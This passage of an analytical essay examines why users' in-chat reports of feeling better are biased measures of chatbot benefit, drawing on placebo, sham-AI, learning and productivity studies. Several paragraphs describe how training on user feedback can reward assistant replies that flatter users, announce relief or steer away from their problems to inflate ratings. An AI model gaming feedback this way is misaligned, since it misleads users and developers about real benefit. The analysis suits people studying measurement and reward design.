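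The first experiment, in which 255 people each tried one condition, had weaker results. A simple story, that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after successes, raised people's ratings both before and after the task. The webcam story didn't raise them significantly. Participants in the second experiment tried both conditions and could easily guess which one the researchers expected to get higher ratings, so some of the difference in their ratings may come from wanting to give the right answer.

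von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, used an ordinary computer mouse. They told 28 students that in one condition predictive AI would smooth the cursor's movements, and that in another an AI would use signals from a sensor on the hand. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for both sham versions. After using them, however, the students didn't rate the sham versions as significantly easier to use or less tiring, and their speed and accuracy didn't change. The sensor version even scored 73 out of 100 for usability, compared with 83 for the plain mouse, though this difference was not reliable either.

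In interviews afterwards, the same students called the predictive version "smoother" and "faster", and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. A user's spontaneous "that was so helpful" is more like these remarks than like answers to a standard questionnaire. If remarks are easier to sway than questionnaire answers, expectation may affect in-conversation reports more than it affects the ratings in most studies. But 28 people are too few to rule out a small effect on the ratings, and the students may have wanted to please an interviewer who had put effort into setting up the sensor.

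People's expectations of AI may be harder to lower than to raise. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants expected a sham AI to improve their performance even when the researchers described it negatively, and they kept that opinion after using it. If nearly everyone expects AI to help, that expectation raises reported improvement by a similar amount for every chatbot, so it distorts comparisons between chatbots less than an advertisement that raises reported improvement for only one.

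*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used an advertisement, in the form of a landing page, to change what people thought a chatbot could do. It then gave them three tasks, which included recreating a target image and writing a message about a job. Participants answered matching questions before and after the tasks, such as whether they expected the chatbot to be useful and whether they had found it useful. The study concluded that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

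The experiment closest to emotional support is by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023). MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 310 people talked with a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told a third of them that it cared about their well-being, a third that it had no motives and a third that it would try to deceive them. In the group told that it cared, 88% believed the description, compared with 44% in the group warned about deception. People in the "caring" group rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly, although all three groups used the same software.

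They also wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly in turn, so the difference in tone grew as the conversation went on. The three groups therefore read different replies, even though they used the same software. Some of the higher marks may reflect conversations that really were more pleasant, which would count towards B. This is also another reason to doubt comparisons of mood at the start and end of a chat, since a description on a welcome screen can change how the mood of the text develops. According to MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, the descriptions had stronger effects on people who talked to a chatbot using GPT-3, which is primitive by current standards, than on people who talked to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

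Users can also form misleading expectations from experience. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment…*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) asked students to play doctors and decide whether to give a drug to each of 50 fictitious patients, 35 of whom recovered regardless. Students who heard nothing about side effects used the drug more often than students who heard that it caused a permanent rash, and they judged it more effective. The frequency of use accounted for the whole difference in their judgements. A free chatbot is about as easy to use as a drug without side effects. Someone who opens it whenever they feel bad will see many recoveries follow a chat and few happen without one, and will probably expect more from the next chat.

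### Politeness

*On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Orne, 1962) concludes that people in experiments try to be good participants. The psychiatrist Martin Orne had looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to do it. He gave them about 2,000 sheets, each with 224 sums, and told them to keep working. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. Orne then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they carried on for hours. He used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal to participants what the experimenter hopes to find.

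Orne and Scheibe (1964) showed that cues about what an experimenter expects can produce symptoms. They left two groups of ten people alone in the same ordinary room for four hours. One group first gave a medical history, signed a release form and learned about a "panic button". The other group was told they were controls. People in the first group showed more of the restlessness and confusion that psychologists then associated with sensory deprivation, although they had not undergone it. An app that opens with a wellness disclaimer and a distress slider, and asks for a second rating at the end, gives users a similarly obvious cue that they are expected to feel better.

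Therapy offers a more direct test, because clients often rate a session while the therapist is still in the room. Reese and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about 100 clients to rate their relationship with the therapist in the therapist's presence, alone but with the therapist seeing the answers later, or alone and in confidence. The average ratings did not differ significantly. This is evidence against a large politeness effect, though clients usually rate the relationship highly, which leaves little room for politeness to raise the scores. The study also did not test whether politeness changes clients' reports of their own improvement.

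It is less clear whether people are polite to machines. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) had students work with a computer tutor and then evaluate it. Students who answered on the same computer rated it higher than those who answered on a different computer or on paper, much as people praise a teacher more to her face. But Goldstein and colleagues (2002) found no such politeness towards handheld computers, and Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original experiment and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggested that people stop treating machines socially once the machines are familiar.

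Unlike desktop computers, chatbots can make small talk, so they may still bring out the older habit of being polite to computers. On the other hand, some people are franker with a machine. Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed that a computer controlled it worried less about the impression they made, and showed more sadness, than those who believed that a person did. In WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, users rarely praised a response, which suggests that politeness rarely produces praise. The praise they did give may still have been given out of politeness.

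A developer could measure part of this effect with a simple experiment. After similar conversations, the app could randomly choose whether the chatbot asks "do you feel better?" or a plain form asks the same question on a separate screen. If the choice is made after the chatbot's last reply, B and N would be equal on average in the two groups, so any difference in the answers would be reporting bias. As in the experiment by Nass and colleagues, this would detect only the extra politeness that comes from answering the chatbot directly, not any politeness that users also show to a form. The developer would also have to follow up with people who skip the question, in case they skip one version more often than the other.

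### Memory

A user who is asked "Do you feel better?" has to compare how she feels now with how she felt before, which she must reconstruct from memory. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or its waiting list and had everyone rate their own skills beforehand. About three weeks later, the researchers asked the students to recall those ratings as accurately as they could. Students who had taken the course remembered their ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such tendency. The course did not affect grades, but the students who took it believed they had improved, and months later they remembered their grades as better than they were.

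These students could have reported a large improvement without exaggerating their present skills, because they had lowered their estimate of how skilled they had been at the start. Conway and Ross explained this by people's theories of change. Someone who believes that a course works but doesn't feel especially skilled now can reconcile the two by concluding that she used to be worse.

People also answer questions about change partly by consulting how they feel at the moment. Norman and colleagues (1997) raised this problem in medicine, and Kamper and colleagues (2009) discussed it in *Global Rating of Change Scales*, a review of questions such as "how much has your back improved since the first visit?". A simple check is to compare the answers with separate ratings from the start and the end. If the opening and closing ratings have the same spread and a correlation of r, then the true fall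 in distress has these correlations with them:

$$\text{with the opening rating: } +\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}\qquad\qquad \text{with the closing rating: } -\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

With r = 0.6, as in the earlier example, improvement has a correlation of +0.45 with the starting score and −0.45 with the present score. Accurate answers to "how much better are you?" should show the same pattern. If people report only their present state, the correlations become −0.6 and −1. The users who started in the worst state would then report the least improvement, although regression to the mean gives them the largest falls in score. In medicine, patients' answers about change usually lean towards this second pattern, correlating strongly with their present state and weakly with their starting state.

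Asking users to rate their current state twice, as Youper does, means they don't have to remember their earlier state. But their standards for rating themselves can change between the two ratings, a problem called response shift. Howard and colleagues (1979) encountered it when evaluating a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it. In interviews, they explained that the course had taught them what dogmatism was, and that they had rated themselves too kindly at the start.

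The same thing could happen during a chat. Suppose a user first rates her distress at 8, and the chatbot then helps her see that she is furious as well as sad, and has been for months. Her distress eases a little, but she now thinks it deserved a 10 at the start, so she rates it at 8 again and the ratings show no improvement. Her standard could also shift the other way. After reading how other people cope with far worse troubles, she might rate the same distress at 5, and the ratings would show a 3-point improvement that never happened.

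Howard and colleagues proposed asking people at the end to rate their starting point again, so that they judge their past and present states by the same standard. But this brings back the problem that Conway and Ross found. A lower second rating of the starting point may come from a better understanding or from a revised memory, and we can't tell which from the person's ratings alone.

For a twenty-minute chat, two ratings of distress, one before and one after, are still better than asking users whether they feel better. The first rating is recorded before the chat, so the chat can't change it, and users' standards for rating distress have less time to shift in twenty minutes than during a course. Tying the numbers to specific descriptions, such as "can't concentrate on anything else", should also help keep those standards steady. Both questions should ask "how distressed are you right now?"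 without mentioning the chatbot or the earlier answer. Developers who already have answers to "do you feel better?" can still use them, but should read them mainly as reports of how people feel at the end of the chat.

### When reporting bias cancels

N dropped out of comparisons between responses to the same prompt because it didn't depend on the response. Part of D behaves in the same way. With x and y as before, we can split the bias in two:

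$$D(x,y)=D_0(x)+D_1(x,y)$$

D₀ is the bias that a user brings to any response, such as general courtesy or trust in the brand. It raises her reports on all responses to her prompt equally, so it cancels when a developer compares them. D₁ is the bias that a particular response creates, and it doesn't cancel. In the earlier table, D₀ was 1 for all three replies, while D₁ was 0 for the planning and plain comfort replies and 2 for the flattering one.

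Even D₀ causes problems in some situations. It doesn't cancel when a developer pools single labels from different users, for the same reasons that N doesn't. It can also push answers against the end of the scale. If two replies would leave a user's distress at 2 and 1, and politeness lowers her reports by 2 points, she will answer 0 in both cases, and her answers won't show which reply was better. Finally, the bias cancels only if it is the same for both things being compared. When a company heavily promotes a new model and then compares its ratings with those of the old one, users bring different expectations to the two. Hiding the model's name would solve this, but users have to read the replies they rate, so bias caused by the wording can't be removed in the same way.

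An assistant's wording can bias a user's report through expectation, politeness and memory. The assistant can raise expectations by promising that a breathing exercise brings relief within two minutes. It can appeal to politeness by saying how much it has enjoyed helping, then asking whether it did help. It can influence how the user remembers her earlier state by saying, "When you first wrote you were in pieces, and look how far you've come." It can also tell the user that she must already feel lighter, so that she has to either agree or contradict an assistant that has been kind to her.

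Such sentences aren't always empty, because what a helper says about people's feelings can change those feelings. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Locher, Koechlin and colleagues, 2019) discusses harmful examples, including trauma debriefing, a session in which survivors talk through what happened and learn which reactions to expect. Debriefing failed to prevent post-traumatic stress, and in some studies the people who received it ended up with more symptoms than the comparison groups. Hearing about the symptoms may have led people to expect them, or to judge their existing reactions as more serious. A prediction of relief might likewise help some people. Telling a user that she must be feeling lighter may therefore raise both B and D₁, and her closing rating can't show how much it raised each.

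How much harm D₁ does depends on how widely it varies. Suppose a developer can get several replies to the same prompt and always keeps the one with the best report. Across the replies, benefit has a standard deviation of σ_B, response-created bias has one of σ_D, and both follow bell curves. If the two are unrelated, the share of the winning reply's advantage that is real benefit is, on average,

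$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_D^2}$$

Regression to the mean also applies when replies, rather than people, are selected for high reports. If benefit and bias vary equally across replies, half of the selected reply's apparent advantage is real. If the standard deviation of benefit (σ_B) is 0.5 points and that of bias (σ_D) is 1 point, only a fifth is real. The best-rated of four replies would then look 1.15 points better than average but be only 0.23 points better. Because that is still an improvement, reports can be useful even when their bias is large.

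The result changes if benefit and bias are correlated. The correlation could be negative if, for example, challenging a user's version of the quarrel helps her but annoys her, while agreeing with every word pleases her but keeps the quarrel going. With the same standard deviations, if the correlation is below −0.5 (in general, below −σ_B/σ_D), the replies with the best reports do less good than the average reply, and choosing among more of them makes matters worse. The correlation could be positive if people tend to be most grateful for the replies that help them most. Reports would then pick out good replies better than if benefit and bias were unrelated, but unless the correlation were perfect, the bias would still put some replies in the wrong order. At a correlation of 0.5, the best-reported of four replies would be 0.39 points better than average, compared with 0.51 without response-created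 bias. The experiments on placebos and sham AI can't be used to estimate this correlation, because they changed what people believed about one treatment or system and did not compare replies.

Unlike a pill, whose ingredients stay the same whatever patients report, a policy in training changes in response to users' reports. If replies that announce relief get slightly better reports, training makes such replies more common, and then reinforces whichever versions of the announcement work best. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and without the model having any concept of deception. Both σ_D and the correlation can therefore change during training, and researchers have since observed models learning to exploit users' feedback in this way.

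## When do felt and measured improvement come apart?

Asthma patients can report how much easier their breathing feels while a machine measures how well they breathe. Distress ratings can't be checked this way because there is no independent measure of distress. According to *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop*, the placebo researcher Ted Kaptchuk turned to asthma because it allows this comparison. His earlier trial was in irritable bowel syndrome, whose symptoms are largely subjective.

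### The asthma trial

*Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) compared four conditions in the same patients, all of whom responded to albuterol, a drug that opens the airways. Over 12 visits, patients received an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment three times each, in random order. At every visit, the researchers measured how much air the patient could force out in one second, before the treatment and then every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients also rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), which the researchers converted to percentages. Of the 46 patients who started, 39 finished.

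| | Increase in lung function | Improvement that patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 21% |

The bottom row estimates N, the change that would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the other rows leaves a gain in lung function of 13 points for albuterol and less than half a point for either placebo. For patients' reports, it leaves 29 points for albuterol, 24 for the placebo inhaler and 25 for sham acupuncture. So patients reported much more improvement with any of the three treatments than with none, but only slightly more with albuterol than with the placebos, even though only albuterol opened their airways.

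Albuterol got the highest rating, and its 5-point lead over the placebo inhaler was not statistically significant but may be real. In a trial with separate groups, researchers would need about 360 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size. With lung function as the outcome, they would need fewer than ten. A developer with millions of conversations could detect such small differences, but only if reporting bias didn't differ by a similar amount between the replies being compared.

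The trial shows that patients' reports of improvement can differ from changes in their lung function, but not whether patients on placebo felt less breathless or only said so. Wechsler and colleagues thought politeness was an unlikely explanation because even untreated patients reported some improvement, whereas a wish to please the researchers should have led them to report none. But politeness could still have raised the ratings of the three treatments, and most patients believed they were getting a genuine treatment, including 66% of those with the placebo inhaler and 85% of those with sham acupuncture. Patients also didn't rate their symptoms before each treatment, and the scale couldn't record worsening.

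### Learning

Students who tell a chatbot "I get it now" are also describing a feeling, and a test can show whether they are right. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In maths revision sessions, some students could use GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Others could use GPT Tutor, a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Teachers had helped design the hints. A third group had only their notes and textbook. Everyone then took an exam without any of these resources.

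On the practice problems, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group did about the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but didn't think they had learned less as a result. The Hechinger Report adds that GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they hadn't.

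Both groups were too optimistic, so their beliefs fail the measurement test. GPT Base students thought they had lost nothing when they had fallen behind, and GPT Tutor students thought they had gained when they had only kept level. The beliefs do better on the ranking test, because a developer who used them to compare the two tools would have correctly chosen GPT Tutor. But the same developer would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base was no worse than a textbook.

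The practice scores, though objective, were misleading too, because they measured what students could produce with GPT-4's help, whereas the exam measured what they could do alone. The practice score may be the right measure for a student who only needs to finish a worksheet tonight, but not for one who wants to learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three more randomised experiments with the same pattern, in which AI help improved people's maths and reading performance but reduced their persistence and performance on later tasks without it.

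Other students have learned more with AI and judged its effect quite well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test without AI the same day, and 3.9 points higher on another a week later. At the end, they asked all the students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. The average estimate of the students with AI was close to the measured effect, while the students without AI overestimated it.

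The average estimate could be accurate even if individual students misjudged their gains, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Individual gains probably differed, since students used AI in different ways. Those who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but lost that advantage a week later when they wrote without it. Those who mainly used it to explain things did better than the group without AI on both tests. Students chose how to use AI, so differences between them could partly explain these results.

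A study of physics teaching without any AI is more troubling for anyone who wants to rank replies by what users say. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned college students to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class with the same content and handouts. Students in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, those at the lecture agreed more strongly that they had "learned a great deal", and the researchers got the same results when they repeated the experiment the next semester.

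Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook the extra effort of the active class for a sign that they were learning badly. If so, that effort both raised the benefit and lowered the ratings. This would be the negative correlation between benefit and response-created bias that makes choosing the best-reported reply counterproductive. The study compared only two teaching methods, so it can't estimate that correlation for chatbot replies. But a chatbot's hint that leaves a student struggling for ten minutes may teach her more than a smooth explanation, even if she thanks the chatbot less for it.

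*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a similar reversal. On the first of two tasks, participants in the baseline condition rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average but got the lowest grades in the study, averaging 1.90 out of 3. Participants in another condition rated their understanding at 4.32, the lowest of any experimental condition, but their grades averaged 2.36.

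Not all students undervalue effort, however. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. They had already completed a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. By contrast, in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The classes in that study weren't assigned at random, but the two results suggest that the bias differs between groups of learners, so a developer couldn't remove it by adding a fixed bonus to every demanding reply.

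### Work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared software developers' beliefs about AI with the time their work took. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether developers could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

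Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At these averages, developers would expect a task that needs 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, and would believe afterwards that it had taken 80, when it had taken 119.

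The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with actual completion times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which corresponds to B in the equation for a user's reported change. Someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. The developers still misjudged the difference after completing about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without.

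The completion times also came from the developers, who logged them after each task. Screen recordings of some of the work provided a partial check. The developers' logged hours therefore conflicted with their own estimates of AI's effect. Logging hours doesn't require an opinion about AI, because the random assignment provides the comparison. That is another reason for an app to ask users how distressed they are now instead of whether the chatbot helped.

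Some developers said working with AI took less effort. If that was common, they may have been right that AI helped them but wrong that it saved time. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) raises a similar possibility about students learning to test software. They rated general-purpose AI as more helpful than TestCompass, a tool that only makes recommendations, but their tests didn't cover significantly more of the requirements. The ratings may have reflected how convenient the AI was for the task. A user's "that was helpful" could also be an accurate report of saved effort, and AI developers would misread it if they took it as evidence of better work or more learning.

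The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about present tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Ten developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4% faster, but the uncertainty range for both estimates extended to a 9% slowdown. Both speedup estimates are probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all (METR, 2026).

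Tools have improved further since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program run faster. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

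The 2025 trial is still useful evidence about self-perception, because people can misjudge a speedup as well as a slowdown. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for value were lower, with AI making their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value may rise less than speed if people use AI for tasks that matter little. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, and may have corrected for it or overcorrected.

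METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. But seven extreme answers are weak evidence about typical ones, and the 2025 trial was the only study METR knew of that had compared people's beliefs with their own measured results on the same outcome. So nobody knows how far users of present tools misjudge their gains.

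### When self-reports and measurements both fall short

Self-reports don't always make a treatment look more effective. Cuijpers and colleagues (2010) pooled 48 trials of therapy for depression that used both patients' questionnaires and clinicians' ratings. The effect of therapy was about 0.2 standard deviations smaller when patients rated their own symptoms than when clinicians did. On the 0–10 distress scale used earlier, that would be 0.4 points.

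The clinicians' ratings aren't objective outcomes either, because they rest largely on what patients say. Clinicians may have reported more improvement because they hoped for it, or patients may have been slow to notice it. The two kinds of scale may also weight symptoms such as poor sleep differently. So the result doesn't show that the patients were right, only that an outside rater can report more improvement than the patient does. Replacing users' ratings with a language model's judgement of the conversation therefore won't necessarily make the scores less inflated. The questionnaires in these trials also differ from a thank-you at the end of a chat, because they ask about particular symptoms and not about whether the therapist helped.

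Objective measures can also miss a benefit that people feel. *Is nebulized saline a placebo in COPD?* tested salt-water mist in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes breathing difficult. Some used an active nebuliser and others a placebo one. On a scale from 1 (no benefit) to 7, median relief was 3 with the active nebuliser and 1 with the placebo, but lung function barely changed in either group. The mist may have eased something that the lung test doesn't measure.

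The evidence for this is limited. Patients with the active nebuliser started slightly more breathless, so they could improve more through regression to the mean, and afterwards the two groups rated their breathlessness about equally. But the general point doesn't depend on this trial. Even Wechsler and colleagues, who urged doctors to rely more on objective outcomes, wrote that quality of life and emergency visits may matter more to patients than lung function.

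### When the feeling is the goal

Deslauriers and McCarty, two of the researchers in the physics study, compare a pleasant but ineffective lecture to a treatment that makes patients feel they are recovering when they are not. That comparison makes sense for physics, because the students came to learn physics. It is less convincing for someone who simply wants her headache to stop. If the headache no longer hurts, she has what she asked for. This suggests an argument that in some cases the user's word is the outcome itself:

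1. What a person in pain, loneliness or distress wants is to feel better.
2. She has better access to how she feels than anyone else has.
3. So if she sincerely says that she feels better, she has got what she wanted, and no other measurement can overrule her.

Researchers test painkillers mainly by asking patients how much pain they have. In its 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts such reports as evidence that a drug works, and recommends them for effects that patients know best, such as pain relief. If a brain scan showed less pain in a patient who still reported severe pain, doctors would doubt the scan.

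One objection is that what people say can differ from what they feel. The woman who argued with her sister may write "much better, thanks" to end the conversation politely, or may not have noticed that she is still angry. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that the second premise requires only that she has the best access to her feelings, not perfect access. An observer would have to infer them from her words and behaviour, and could easily do worse. The argument also concerns sincere reports, so politeness is a reason to ask more carefully rather than ignore the answer.

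That reply seems right, and it fits how medicine treats these reports. Researchers ask patients standard questions about their pain, keep them from knowing which treatment they received where possible, and compare their answers with those of a control group. They trust patients to say how much pain they feel, but don't rely on them to say what relieved it. The argument overlooks this distinction. A person may know best how she feels now, but she has no special access to how she would have felt without the conversation. In the asthma trial, patients reported a 21% improvement after no treatment. So even if her report settles whether she feels better, it doesn't settle B.

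Another objection is that relief can lead people to neglect a real problem. *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a US health agency's summary of the trial, points out that asthma treatment aims to improve lung function as well as relieve symptoms, and that untreated asthma has consequences. A patient who feels much better after a placebo inhaler might put off getting a drug that would open her airways. Similarly, loneliness can be a sign that someone has too few people in her life, and a chatbot that eases the feeling every evening might make her less likely to look for company.

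But much distress, such as grief, doesn't come from a problem that anyone can fix, and refusing comfort in those cases would be cruel. Where there is a problem, relief may make it easier to deal with. The woman may be able to phone her sister only once she has stopped shaking. Adults are also entitled to want comfort first and solutions later.

These are strong reasons to comfort people, but they don't show that the closing report captures everything that matters. Relief may help someone act or give her a reason not to, and a rating at the end of a chat comes too early to show which. The first premise also holds only when feeling better is all she wants. The asthma patient wants to stay out of hospital as well as breathe easily tonight. So the argument works best for brief comfort when nothing else is at stake.

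### What could check a report

Users who write "thanks, that helped" can have very different goals, so the developer needs to know what a user wanted before choosing which outcome to measure. The developer can often learn this from the user's opening message. Some users want more than one thing. A student with an exam tomorrow may want both to understand algebra and to stop panicking, and a reply could achieve one without the other.

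Decisions are the hardest to check. If a user decides to leave her job, an app could find out whether she left, but not how her life would have gone if she had stayed. People also change their minds for good reasons, so a reversed decision isn't necessarily a bad one. A developer, by contrast, can often check code within minutes. If a user writes "it works!" after trying one input, further tests can reveal whether the program fails on others.

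Objective outcomes shouldn't always overrule the user's report. If a user says she feels calmer but she sleeps badly, her report may still be right, because a noisy neighbour may have kept her awake. If a student says she understands a topic but can't solve a new problem, the failure is much stronger evidence that her report is wrong.

| What the user wants | What her in-conversation report can establish | Objective outcome that could check it |
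|---|---|---|
| Comfort | How she feels at that moment, apart from any reporting bias | No direct check; sleep that night or a return to normal activities would be indirect evidence |
| Understanding | That the explanation felt clear | Her score on new problems without AI |
| A decision | That she has chosen, and how confident she feels | Whether she acts on the choice, though not whether it was the best one |
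| A working program | That it ran correctly on the cases she tried | Tests on other cases; for time saved, a comparison of tasks randomly assigned to AI or no AI |
| Health | How her symptoms feel | Lung function, blood tests or emergency visits, depending on the illness |

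## Do reports at the end of a conversation predict lasting benefit?

Exam results, sleep and emergency visits come days or weeks after a chat. Developers would rather not wait for them, and may hope that a user's closing report predicts how she will be doing later. That hope mixes two claims. The first is that users who report more relief tonight will be doing better next month. The second is that if one reply brings a user more relief tonight than another would, it will also leave her better off next month. Training depends on the second claim, because it changes the replies and not the users. The first is much easier to test, since it takes only a follow-up survey, and a positive result can easily be mistaken for evidence of the second.

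### Predicting across people and across responses

Suppose some users have just quarrelled with a relative, others have been lonely for years, and all of them rate their distress at 8. A random half of each group gets a soothing reply, and the other half gets one that helps them plan what to do. These invented numbers show how far their distress has fallen by the end of the chat and a month later.

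| | Fall by the end of the chat | Fall a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrel, soothing reply | 5 | 6 |
| Quarrel, planning reply | 4 | 7 |
| Long loneliness, soothing reply | 2 | 1 |
| Long loneliness, planning reply | 1 | 2 |

In both groups, the soothing reply brings 1 point more relief by the end of the chat but 1 point less a month later. A developer who chose replies by early relief would therefore pick the one that helps everyone less a month later. A researcher who surveyed these users would still conclude that early relief predicts later relief very well, because the early and later falls have a correlation of 0.87 with equal numbers of users in each row.

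The high correlation arises because quarrels tend to blow over and long loneliness doesn't, whatever the chatbot writes. In the earlier notation, the reported improvement R contains N(x), the change that would have come anyway. Later improvement, L, has a similar part, M(x), plus the lasting benefit of the reply, C(x,y). Ignoring random error, the differences between two replies to the same user are

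$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)=\Delta B+\Delta D,\qquad L(x,y_1)-L(x,y_2)=\Delta C$$

where Δ marks the difference between the two replies. N and M have dropped out. They can make early and later improvement go together across people even when ΔB + ΔD and ΔC have opposite signs, as they do in the table.

Predicting which people will improve more than others is still useful. In *Do Immediate Gains Predict Long-Term Symptom Change?*, Schleider, Abel and Weisz (2019) studied young people with anxiety and depression who took part in a single-session intervention. To learn who would need more treatment, they measured changes from before to after the session in the processes thought to drive recovery. A chatbot company could similarly use closing reports to identify users who felt little relief and check on them, without knowing whether its replies had any effect.

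A large trial of ChatGPT illustrates how the two kinds of evidence can diverge. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial provides evidence about time spent chatting, which developers sometimes treat as a sign of satisfaction, although it isn't a report of improvement.

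People who chose to chat longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. This is a correlation, and some people may have chatted more because they were having a bad month. The engaging voice made people chat longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but the revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people or dependence. So the trial gives no good evidence that making a chatbot more engaging made people lonelier.

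An earlier version of the paper reported that the voices led to better outcomes than text, but that analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which the voices had changed. Six minutes a day was average for people using the engaging voice but unusually high for people using text. The adjustment therefore compared average voice users with unusually keen text users, which lost the benefit of random assignment. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

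### Personal advice compared with talk about hobbies

The most useful trial of a single conversation comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to talk for 20 minutes with one of nine versions of GPT-4o.

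Eight of the versions gave advice on the chosen subject. They covered every combination of three instructions: whether to stress safety, recommend specific actions, and use what the participant had told the researchers. The ninth version talked about the participant's hobbies or interests. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being before the chat and straight after it, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score.

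Right after the chat, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than people who had talked about hobbies, relative to their starting scores (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). A developer who compared the two kinds of conversation by mood at the end would have rated advice lower because of a difference that did not last. The early difference isn't surprising, since talking about a health worry for twenty minutes is less pleasant than talking about gardening.

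The early ranking may still be right, though, because the trial can rule out a large lasting difference in either direction but not a small one. If the difference had faded to a third of its original size, it would have been −0.03, well within the interval. Hobby chats would then still have been slightly better for people three weeks later, and closing mood would have exaggerated the difference but got its direction right.

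A policy rewarded for the user's mood at the end of a conversation could exploit the early difference by changing the subject. If a user brings up her marriage, the policy might earn a higher reward by getting her to talk about her garden. Going by these averages, she would probably feel no worse three weeks later. But the participants came from the general population and mostly had manageable problems, and a well-being score might not register a missed chance to sort out a debt or see a doctor.

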